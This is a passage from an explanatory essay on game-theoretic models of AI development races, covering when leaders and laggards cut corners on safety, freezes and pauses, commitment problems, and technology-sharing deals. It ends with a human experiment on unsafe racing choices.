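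Close rivals put in the most effort in these models, which would support widening the lead if more effort meant more danger. But a laggard might cut its research budget and still be willing to deploy something unsafe. A firm in a patent race pays the full cost of speeding up its research, and that cost often makes it quit. A state that takes risks with a dangerous technology would share the harm from a disaster with its rival, and it considers only its own share when deciding whether to take the risk.

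### What the data on firms show

There is statistical evidence that laggards can become discouraged. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared product market competition with innovation in panel data, which follow the same units over several years. They found strong evidence of an inverted U, in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. A working-paper version (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002) describes the data as UK firms' patenting at the US patent office.

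In this model, the effect of competition on innovation depends on whether firms are level or one is behind. When competition is weak, two firms at the same technological level can both earn comfortable profits, so neither has much reason to innovate. More competition makes a tie less profitable, so each tries to pull ahead. But it discourages a laggard, which has to innovate just to reach that tie. Once competition is intense, more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and total innovation falls.

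Aghion and colleagues report that the data supported two further predictions of the model: the average technological gap between leaders and followers is wider where competition is stronger, and the inverted U is steeper in industries whose firms are technologically closer together.

The most useful finding for an AI race is that a laggard's effort depends on what it would gain by catching up. It may give up if catching up would only let it share a market with thin profits, but the same gap may not discourage it if it hopes to go on to gain a decisive advantage. The data do not show whether laggards become less careful, since patents measure innovation, not precautions. Ordinary firms also seldom regard a competitor's success as almost as bad as a catastrophe.

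### Why the models disagree about a tie

Armstrong and colleagues predict certain disaster when two hostile teams have equal capability. In the second example from Stafford and colleagues, two equally hostile states face a total risk of only 7% when tied. The numbers are not directly comparable, and the models make very different assumptions about what a tied competitor gains by cutting corners.

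In Armstrong and colleagues' model, evenly matched teams undercut each other's safety by tiny amounts until none is left. In the second example, an evenly matched state that wants to go first has to switch from a version with a 1% risk to one with an 11% risk. Even then it wins only 14% of the time, so the extra danger isn't worth it. In the first example, the strongest version wins far more often, so evenly matched states deploy it at a risk of 18%, and a lead is safer. Close rivals in these examples are careful only when the shortcut adds too much risk for the chance of winning it gives them.

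A team in the static model gets only one chance to deploy, whereas Fudenberg and Koh describe the 2022 model as one in which waiting permits further learning. A state that holds back today may master the technology next year, and it may also get to deploy later if its rival's attempt fails. If enmity is low enough, this prospect keeps both states waiting until the technology is safe. In the static model, a tie leads to no safety at all if there is any enmity.

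A lead also gives less protection in the dynamic model. As long as the leader hasn't ended the race, the size of its lead doesn't affect the chance that the laggard's attempt succeeds. A lead helps mainly by letting the leader finish sooner or deploy a stronger version first. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that a race which ends when one side is far enough ahead would be quite different. In such a race, they would expect corner-cutting to peak around the point where the laggard is about to give up.

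### What one would have to measure

Deciding which model fits AI requires knowing whether the laggard could win with its current system, not only how many months behind it is. The laggard has something to gamble for if an inferior system could still give its owner a decisive advantage, but a larger lead makes the gamble pointless if only the most capable system could do so. The decision also requires knowing how likely a hasty deployment is to end in disaster rather than victory. The laggard's own estimate of this matters most, because the laggard will act on it.

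Enmity is just as important and probably harder to observe. A government may exaggerate its fear of a rival's victory to win support for spending, or understate it to seem reasonable in negotiations. Its willingness to accept small losses for safety might be better evidence than its speeches, but even that may be a poor guide to how it would behave if the stakes were much higher.

The claim that catching up makes a laggard more careful is easier to test. Researchers could compare the precautions that different developers took when each first reached a given level of capability. The dynamic model implies that a developer with a more advanced system in reserve should deploy that capability more safely than one at the limit of what it can build. If both took the same precautions, there would be less reason to expect catching up to help. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people who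 had fallen behind chose the unsafe move more often, but they could not make the technology safer by waiting.

Finally, someone would have to establish whether a laggard's less capable system can cause a disaster for everyone. If it can, widening the lead could make the leader safer while the laggard takes greater risks.

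## Who gains from a freeze, an equal ceiling or a pause by the leader

A limit on AI development can preserve, erase or reverse a lead, depending on what the limit restricts. In an invented example, the leader is at 100, the laggard is at 70, and each would gain 5 points a month without a limit. The table shows where they would stand after ten months.

| Arrangement | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
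| No limit | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Freeze | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Equal ceiling at 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Both halve their speed | 125 | 95 | 30 |
| Leader pauses alone | 100 | 120 | Laggard ahead by 20 |

Compared with no limit, the freeze leaves each side 50 points lower and halving speed leaves each side 25 points lower, so neither changes the gap. The ceiling leaves the leader 30 points lower and does not affect the laggard, at least for these ten months. The pause leaves the leader 50 points lower, and the leader loses its lead after month six. Who gains more from an agreement therefore depends on which form the parties choose.

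Even then, the answer depends on whether one measures the gap as a ratio or a difference. Without a limit, the laggard would rise from 70% of the leader's level to 80% in ten months, whereas a freeze would keep it at 70%. If the ratio matters more, a freeze favours the leader.

Equal cuts in speed can also affect the two sides differently. Suppose the laggard is 30 points behind and gains 6 points a month to the leader's 5, so it would draw level in 30 months. Halving both speeds would extend that to 60 months, while cutting both by 2.5 points a month would leave it at 30.

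The effect of a ceiling depends a lot on its height. With a ceiling at 120, the leader reaches the limit after four months and the laggard after ten, so for six months only the leader has a system at the limit. A ceiling at 100 would stop the leader at once and let the laggard catch up in six months. A ceiling at 150 would restrict nobody for the first ten months.

Plan A, the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, works partly like an equal ceiling. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan gives Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms would attract China to a deal, but Friedman thinks they are also the most likely to prevent one. The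 objection is much weaker against a freeze, which would keep Chinese firms at their current level.

### What a freeze leaves running

A freeze on capability can leave the leader less secure even if the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a joint pause, so a follower that secretly resumes development catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. It would need 12 months to catch the leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

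Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when a country has less time to respond to it. Each country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. At half the cost, it lasts until month 31.8. If the follower matches the leader's computing power and needs only 4.4 months to catch up, no agreement is possible at the original cost, but one could begin at half the cost.

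These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the problem would arise in any freeze that let computing power grow, and it would be worse in a long one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a postponement that could last decades.

In Gan's main example, each country would have an even chance of ending up in control if they raced, and each gains 1.5 from the freeze, before paying for monitoring. If the leader had a 55% chance of control instead, the same formulas would give it a gain of 1.56 and the follower 1.44. The follower would then have more reason to break the agreement, which would last only until month 10.8.

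Gan also compares a joint pause with a pause by the leader alone. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause reduces it to 27% if both take part and 29% if only the leader does. The follower's participation helps mainly because the pause can then last longer without the leader losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

That last figure holds only if the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for instance by stopping the other one. If the follower instead carries on until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

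### A leader that waits for its rival

Restraint can also begin without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, which is the rate at which its capability grows. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a constant speed g, which is also between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and the risk generally grows with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns

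profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. Development itself costs nothing, which leaves the fear of disaster as the only reason to slow down. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up, because the system it has already built is still unsafe.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back until the follower catches up. Once safety has caught up too, both advance at speed g. The outcome resembles an equal ceiling that rises with safety, but without a signed agreement. The leader accepts the limit first, and the follower does so once it has caught up.

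Whether this can happen depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem divides the possibilities into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold never keep to it permanently.
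- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

For g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs for the danger are 0.5 and 1.0. The lower cutoff is what each firm gains when both race. Each then advances 1 − g faster than the threshold, and each unit of progress is worth α − β to it, so the gain is (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. If the danger is smaller than this gain, the firms would rather race than pace, even if each could trust the other.

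The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress then hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down, so the leader ignores β and weighs the danger against α alone. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about if it expects the other to keep racing.

### What each arrangement is worth to each firm

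Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader starts at the threshold of 0.20 and the follower at 0.10. The risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3.

If the follower will race forever, the leader can either race now or slow to the speed of safety until the follower catches up, then race. Slowing gives the leader a short safe period but uses up its lead. Per unit of the leader's initial profit, slowing is worth 0.3396 and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader refuses to slow down.

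The figures below come from applying their profit formula to other arrangements with the same starting point. Each figure is a firm's total discounted future profits divided by its own initial profit.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows until they are level, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |
| Leader slows until they are level, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
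| Both pace from the start and keep the gap | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Both stop for good at their present levels | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Both stop for good at the leader's present level | 0.306 | 0.397 |

The leader does best under a deal that preserves its lead while both sides advance safely. The follower also gains from this deal compared with racing, but it gains over twice as much if the leader waits. The follower therefore has good reason to reject the deal if it expects the leader to wait anyway, but should accept it if it expects a race. A refusal could mean that the follower expects the leader to wait without a deal.

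The firms disagree most about a fixed ceiling at the leader's present level, because the follower prefers it to a race and the leader does not. A permanent freeze is slightly worse than racing for both, since they give up all the progress that advances in safety would have allowed.

In this example, a perpetual race is certain to end in disaster, but the firms still prefer it to a freeze because they heavily discount the future. Their payoffs include only the profits they would lose in a disaster, not the losses to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of those wider losses.

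The follower has reason to keep racing while it is behind, because its progress raises its profits without adding to the danger and also shortens the leader's wait. If the follower slowed down, waiting would become less attractive to the leader, and the leader might race instead.

### When the leader never waits

If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever. In the example, this happens once the more advanced firm is about 0.65 above the threshold. Even level firms would not pause at that point, because the chance of disaster before safety caught up would be more than 90%. The model therefore predicts the least restraint in some of the most dangerous situations. A leader that might be willing to wait has to do so before safety falls that far behind.

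Fudenberg and Koh's proof implies that widening the gap can also switch a leader from waiting to racing, but never from racing to waiting. In the example, a leader on the threshold waits for a follower that is 0.1 behind. Solving for the point at which it would rather race gives a gap of about 0.29. Beyond that, it would spend so long giving up its advantage that the safe period afterwards wouldn't be worth it. A leader on the threshold waits regardless of the gap only if the risk is above the upper cutoff.

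This casts some doubt on the claim that widening a lead calms a race, and it conflicts with the model by Roussel and colleagues. In that model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of AI, while a pause removes that risk but is equivalent to losing 0.15 in capability. The table shows each state's thresholds for the harm from losing control, relative to the benefit of winning safely, calculated from the model's formulas for hostile states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible.

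| Leader's advantage | Leader joins a shared pause | Laggard joins a shared pause | Leader pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | At any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose both states put the cost of losing control at 2. They race if the leader has the smaller lead, but with the larger lead, the leader pauses alone while the laggard keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If both put the cost at 5, they both pause with either lead, because the leader is willing to pause regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

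The models give different results because they make different assumptions about how a pause affects the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' one-off contest, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can give up 0.15 and still be the favourite. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps advancing until it catches up. A leader with a wider lead can more easily give up a fixed amount, but it loses more if it waits for the follower to draw level. Whether a wider lead encourages a real leader to pause therefore depends partly on whether the leader could restart before its rival caught up.

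Both models nevertheless predict that the laggard will be harder to restrain than the leader. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this is because the laggard has less chance of winning if both pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is because the laggard loses nothing by racing while behind.

### Models that rivals cannot see

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. If new systems stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, how long this delay can be before pacing breaks down depends on the risk.

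One unit of time here is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. If the risk above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged, solving the condition for pacing shows that firms can sustain it only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61. A cheating firm would build up a lead of 0.30 in that time. If the risk is 0.6, the longest workable delay drops to 0.09, because the cheating firm has less to fear from a race.

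If the effective hazard is at least 1.0, pacing can continue however long the delay, since each firm would keep to the threshold out of concern for its own survival. If it is below 0.5, prompt disclosure can't help. Better information matters most between these values, where firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their internal systems, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest as a way to shorten or remove the delay.

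But more transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a companion model in which a firm that stops can never restart. If news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both firms may race until disaster. Faster news makes it easier to respond, but it also makes it more attractive to wait for the rival to stop first. When the firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster news can remove the equilibrium in which both stop early. Even faster news then restores it.

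### How far the waiting result extends

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms. With three, the leader would need confidence in every rival that could catch up, because a single firm racing past the others would bring back the danger that waiting was meant to avoid. *Racing to Ruin* extends one result about stopping to any number of firms. No firm goes beyond a certain point if each immediately sees when another stops and knows that the last one left would stop too. The argument assumes that stops are irreversible and that firms know their rivals are rational. Roussel and colleagues model only two states but expect that more would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

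Both firms also have the same top speed, so the follower can never catch a leader that races. If the follower's top speed in the earlier example is 0.75 instead of 1, the leader gets about 0.376 by waiting and 0.371 by racing. It still waits, but the gain from waiting drops from 0.025 to 0.005, because the leader gains more from racing when the follower is slower. If the follower were faster than the leader, the lead would disappear even without a pause.

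Gan's model allows unequal speeds and lets the follower learn from the leader. The follower's research is slow, so the leader can keep its lead while devoting only about 0.9% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But the chance of global catastrophe is still 72% at roughly that pace. The follower can cause a catastrophe itself, and Gan assumes the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate.

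In Gan's model, capping the leader's monthly risk can make a catastrophe more likely overall. The cap lowers the chance that the leader's own programme causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, if one ignores the follower. But when the follower is racing, the same cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. This is because the cap slows the leader mainly towards the end of the race, when a follower that catches up has a very capable and poorly understood system. This effect can't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a follower adds no danger while it is behind.

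In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at speed g whatever the firms do. But a pause could slow that progress if researchers need the newest systems to improve safety. With a constant risk of 0.6, pacing is possible at g = 0.5. If g fell to 0.25, the lower cutoff would rise to 0.75 and only racing would remain. A pause could instead speed up progress on safety if firms used it to move more staff and computing power into that work.

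In Gan's model, each country's safety depends on its own research, so the terms of a pause can affect it. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, a 36-month joint pause leaves a 1.6% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%. If the risk in Gan's agreement example falls by the same proportion, the agreement stays worthwhile until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, provided the extra inspections don't cost too much. The commitment makes the freeze more valuable to both countries without changing the gap between them.

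## Why trailing sides ask for guarantees, and what sharing technology does

A laggard may refuse an agreement that would benefit it because it expects the leader to break the terms later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the agreement to a damaging contest, but one of them will eventually have a reason to break it, and nobody can force that side to comply.

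In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used this idea to explain why states fight even when they agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives. A declining state may attack a rising rival early, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, when the rival could demand more. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was strong enough, it could have broken the promise and Austria would have had to accept that. In Fearon's view, such a deal was so clearly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

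### When a bargain fails

Suppose A would win a war against B 40% of the time today and 60% of the time next year, and a war would destroy a tenth of whatever they are fighting over. By fighting now, B can expect 0.6 × 0.9, or 54% of the original value, and A can expect 36%. Both would therefore prefer any permanent split that gave B between 54% and 64% to war. But next year A could expect 54% from a war, so it would accept no less, leaving B with at most 46%. If B cares enough about later years, it fights now. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 50%, A could insist on only 45%, leaving B with as much as 55%, and B would do better to keep the peace.

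The general condition comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could secure alone. For very patient states in this example, that means

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. With d at 0.1, any rise of more than about 11 percentage points leads to war.

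Powell finds the same mechanism in models where the wasteful option is a coup, or a government shielding its policies from opponents, instead of war. An AI race also fits, because each side has some chance of winning by racing, and the risk of disaster lowers the prize's expected value.

Suppose B has a 30% chance of winning a race against A that ends in disaster one time in five. If winning is worth 1 and losing or disaster is worth 0, racing is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to B and 0.56 to A. A offers B 30% of the benefits of advanced AI if B stops, which is better for both. But if A carries on for two years while B stands still, B's chance of winning a restarted race might fall to 10%, making that race worth only 0.08 to B. A then has little reason to hand over 30%. B can foresee this, so it keeps racing.

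If both stop, B may keep its 30% chance and its bargaining power. A freeze is therefore easier for B to trust than a deal in which only B stops. A freeze could still weaken B if A used the time to build data centres or earn more from its better systems.

The leader can also be the declining side. If B is catching up, A may want to use its advantage before it disappears. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post, applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

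Powell discusses a model, also by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. The weaker state gives way repeatedly, even though each concession invites another demand, as long as each piece of land changes the balance of power only slightly. War comes when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would make the other side much stronger. If AI capability gives power gradually, a series of limited agreements might work. But a laggard would find it much harder to stop just short of a level it thought would be decisive.

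Fearon also describes how a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, which removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting others make compensating gains after one of them won territory.

### Refusing because the other side gains more

A laggard might also object to an agreement simply because it helps the leader more. Suppose a deal would give the leader 10 and the laggard 5, and without a deal both get nothing. The laggard accepts if it cares only about its own gain, but refuses if it dislikes each unit the leader gains more than half as much as it values a unit of its own.

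International relations scholars have argued for decades about how often states think like this. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mainly want to do well themselves and that institutions can help them cooperate without a world government. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood how the lack of a world government makes states unwilling to cooperate. Realists like Grieco expect states to worry about relative gains, meaning who gains more.

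Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the disagreement to the constraints states face, whereas earlier work had mostly traced it to what states want. On this view, B could care only about its own welfare and still object to A's larger gain if A might later use it to harm B. B would not object if A could not use the gain that way.

Fearon took this further in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He counts a refusal to cooperate as a relative-gains problem only if every way of dividing the benefits would leave at least one party afraid that the other will use its gains for military or economic coercion. That makes it a commitment problem. He found little evidence of such problems in the trade disputes that Grieco and others had studied. Governments had bargained hard for an advantage but showed little sign of fearing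 coercion by their trading partners. AI is more likely to fit the definition, because many of the people and governments in the race expect the winner to gain military power.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. For example, if a third country, C, gains nothing from the deal, B falls 5 behind A by signing but moves 5 ahead of C, an advantage it would give up by refusing. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that analyses like Snidal's depend on two inaccurate assumptions, so the effect of adding states remains in dispute. Either way, a race that the United States and China dominate is close to the two-state case, where Snidal too expects the problem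 to be serious.

A state that refuses an agreement may also simply be holding out for a better share. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that when a fixed good is divided, one side gets less if the other gets more. Fearon's 1998 article argues that a long time horizon makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because the parties will have to live with its terms for longer. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only when the American delegation's authority was about to expire.

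Such delays can be short. In one of Fearon's examples, winning the stand-off is worth 20% more than giving in, and both sides discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the most wasteful equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. It takes a deadline or a better offer to move a laggard that is holding out. A laggard that fears betrayal needs terms that will still protect it when the leader is stronger, and a more generous promise won't provide them.

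### Sharing discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, proposes an arrangement meant to meet this need. The leader would share some of its discoveries, and the laggard would stop pursuing the most powerful technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that those without nuclear weapons are not building them.

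In the model, two states have different stocks of basic AI knowledge. In each period, a state can fund research, which may add one discovery to its stock and may also cause an accident that harms both states. The states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of what only it knows. Any discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI. If it is, the race ends, the winner receives a lasting benefit and the loser suffers lasting harm. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries this will take.

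Under the deal, B does no research. Whenever A makes a discovery, it gives B one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. A does not have to share anything when it reaches transformative AI. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which usually means racing. A is certain to finish first, and B gets new technology without having to develop it. There are also fewer accidents, since only A tests new designs.

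B never catches up, unlike the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader waits. The deal only guarantees that B won't fall further behind before transformative AI arrives. It doesn't protect B afterwards, because the model gives neither state any further moves. B accepts that it will lose because it values the shared technology and would probably lose a race anyway.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

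Stafford and Trager give an example in which research produces a discovery 40% of the time, one frontier discovery in ten is transformative, and the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning. The figures below come from solving the model with those values, in units where one period of research costs 1. They show each state's expected future payoff when it decides whether to keep to the deal, excluding what it would earn anyway from knowledge it already has.

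| Gap in discoveries | Leader shares | Leader stops sharing | Laggard keeps to the deal | Laggard resumes research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 24.9 | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | −2.4 | −8.2 |

The deal works only at a gap of two, a pattern Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of one, B has too good a chance of overtaking A to give up. At a gap of three, B would accept the deal, but A has so little to fear from a race that it prefers to keep its discoveries.

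High stakes make the deal possible here, because A will share in return for B's restraint only if losing would harm it more than winning would benefit it. If the harm and benefit are equal, B accepts second place at any gap, but A refuses to share at any gap. Even when B is only one discovery behind, A gets 29.4 by keeping its discovery and 28.2 by sharing it.

Other values give different results. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind drops out without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share with a very distant laggard just to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary advances are extremely valuable, both sides race regardless of the gap.

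In the model, therefore, a wider lead calms a race only under some conditions. In the example, widening the lead from two discoveries to three would break a workable agreement, and both states would race until one reached transformative AI. A lead measured in discoveries has no obvious equivalent in months, so the example can't show whether any real gap is in the range where an agreement would work.

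### Why paying the laggard can fail

If A paid B a single large sum to stop, B could take the money and carry on racing unless some authority could enforce the contract.

Regular payments have a different weakness. B does no research and receives no technology, so the gap keeps growing. Suppose A would stop paying once B was ten discoveries behind, because B would then have no hope of winning and would not resume racing. When B is nine behind, it knows that A's next discovery will end the payments, so it resumes racing while it still has a chance. A expects this and sees no point in paying at nine. B then has the same reason to resume at eight, and the same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so they never reach an agreement.

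If A shares technology, the gap stays the same and B's threat to resume racing remains as strong as it was at the start, so A still has a reason to keep its side of the bargain. In Powell's terms, the agreement prevents the shift in power that would otherwise destroy it.

Payments can work, sometimes even where sharing does not. If discoveries are rare, payments may continue for so long that B is content to take them. A growing gap also makes B less likely to rejoin the race after an unexpected event. Stafford and Trager find that sharing has the advantage when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away.

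A deal can hold even if neither side sees everything the other does. In one extension, B can research in secret, but an accident would expose the research. B may still keep to the deal if research is expensive and transformative AI is distant. In another, B can't see A's discoveries, so A shares one unit of technology at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave A with nothing to share, and B can't tell whether A was unlucky or cheating.

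### The leader's objections

A leader will worry that sharing knowledge makes its rival stronger. Friedman, for example, objects that Plan A would give Chinese firms algorithms and time to catch up. Stafford and Trager answer that the leader shares only older discoveries and keeps its lead while the laggard does no research of its own. But if the agreement collapses, the laggard resumes research from a higher level than it started at. The leader can't easily remove that danger, because the laggard's ability to restart makes the leader's promise credible.

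The laggard might also misuse what it receives. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, but they reply that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made states less likely to start a weapons programme, and that the prospect of assistance persuaded some to join. Such comparisons can't fully settle what would have happened without the assistance, since states that already wanted weapons may have been more eager to receive assistance.

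Sharing can make the laggard safer as well, if it learns from the leader's mistakes. The model assumes that transferred technology carries no risk of failure. This is a strong assumption for AI, because a system that one country has used safely could still cause harm when another uses it. The calculations also cover only the two competitors. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a deal that suits both might be bad for everyone else, and that a complete ban might be better for the most dangerous technologies.

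It is also hard to separate what the leader shares from what the laggard gives up. Civilian nuclear technology overlaps with weapons technology, and the boundary may be no clearer for general-purpose AI. The model avoids this problem by treating knowledge as a single sequence of steps, with the leader sharing the earlier ones. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule.

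### Forms a guarantee can take

Sharing research is one of several ways to reassure a laggard. The table applies the logic of the commitment problem to the main options.

| Guarantee | What the laggard gets | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quota | Permission to do more of the restricted work than the leader | The laggard catches up, then refuses an equal limit |
| Later deadline | Time to keep developing after the leader stops | The laggard withdraws when its own deadline arrives |
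| Shared technology | Knowledge that it keeps even if the deal ends | The leader hides its best discoveries or stops sharing |
| Access to the product | Use of the leader's systems without the knowledge behind them | The leader cuts off access |
| Right of withdrawal | Permission to resume if the terms no longer suit it | The laggard is by then too far behind to compete |

A quota or a deadline lets the laggard strengthen itself through its own work, so it depends less on the leader's goodwill. The leader then bears more of the risk, because it has to hold back first and trust the laggard to stop later.

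Access to its systems is probably the easiest guarantee for a leader to offer. Stafford and Trager mention it as another form of compensation, for example through an interface that lets the laggard use a system without learning how it works. But if the laggard stops its own research and the gap grows, the leader could eventually cut off access for the same reason it would stop paying. A right to withdraw would help the laggard only if it had kept enough researchers and computing power to start again, and the leader might see those preparations as a plan to cheat.

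## Experiments with people who race

Few researchers have tested whether people put in a race behave as the models predict. The most direct attempt is the July 2026 experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which pairs of strangers acted as rival technology companies online.

### A race for £2

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, whatever the other player chose. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player who had moved more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

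Players risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of a player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a loser kept the points from each round however often they had chosen Unsafe.

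Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Pairs in the two riskier groups therefore had a lot to gain from both choosing Safe, but they had no way to agree to do so in the game.

### What predicted an unsafe move

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis. They had registered a prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race, but it did not.

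Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than risk. In regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant.

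In a further exploratory analysis of the data, the strongest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player whose own last move was Safe, the coefficient is about 0.6 in the most detailed regressions, which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

The effect is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. The coefficient is 0.28, which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 57%. It narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057, where p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect). But this regression may understate a rival's influence. The players were strangers matched at random, so if both members of a pair played Unsafe unusually often, it may be partly because they copied each other, and the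 regression would count that copying as part of the pair's baseline.

The result in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less secure. In one regression, being a step further ahead made Unsafe play less likely (coefficient −0.30, p = 0.048). If the regression leaves out the player's first move of the race, the coefficient is −0.24 (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. The table is based on the first regression and shows how a one-step lead would change play in each situation, for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level.

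| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 55% |

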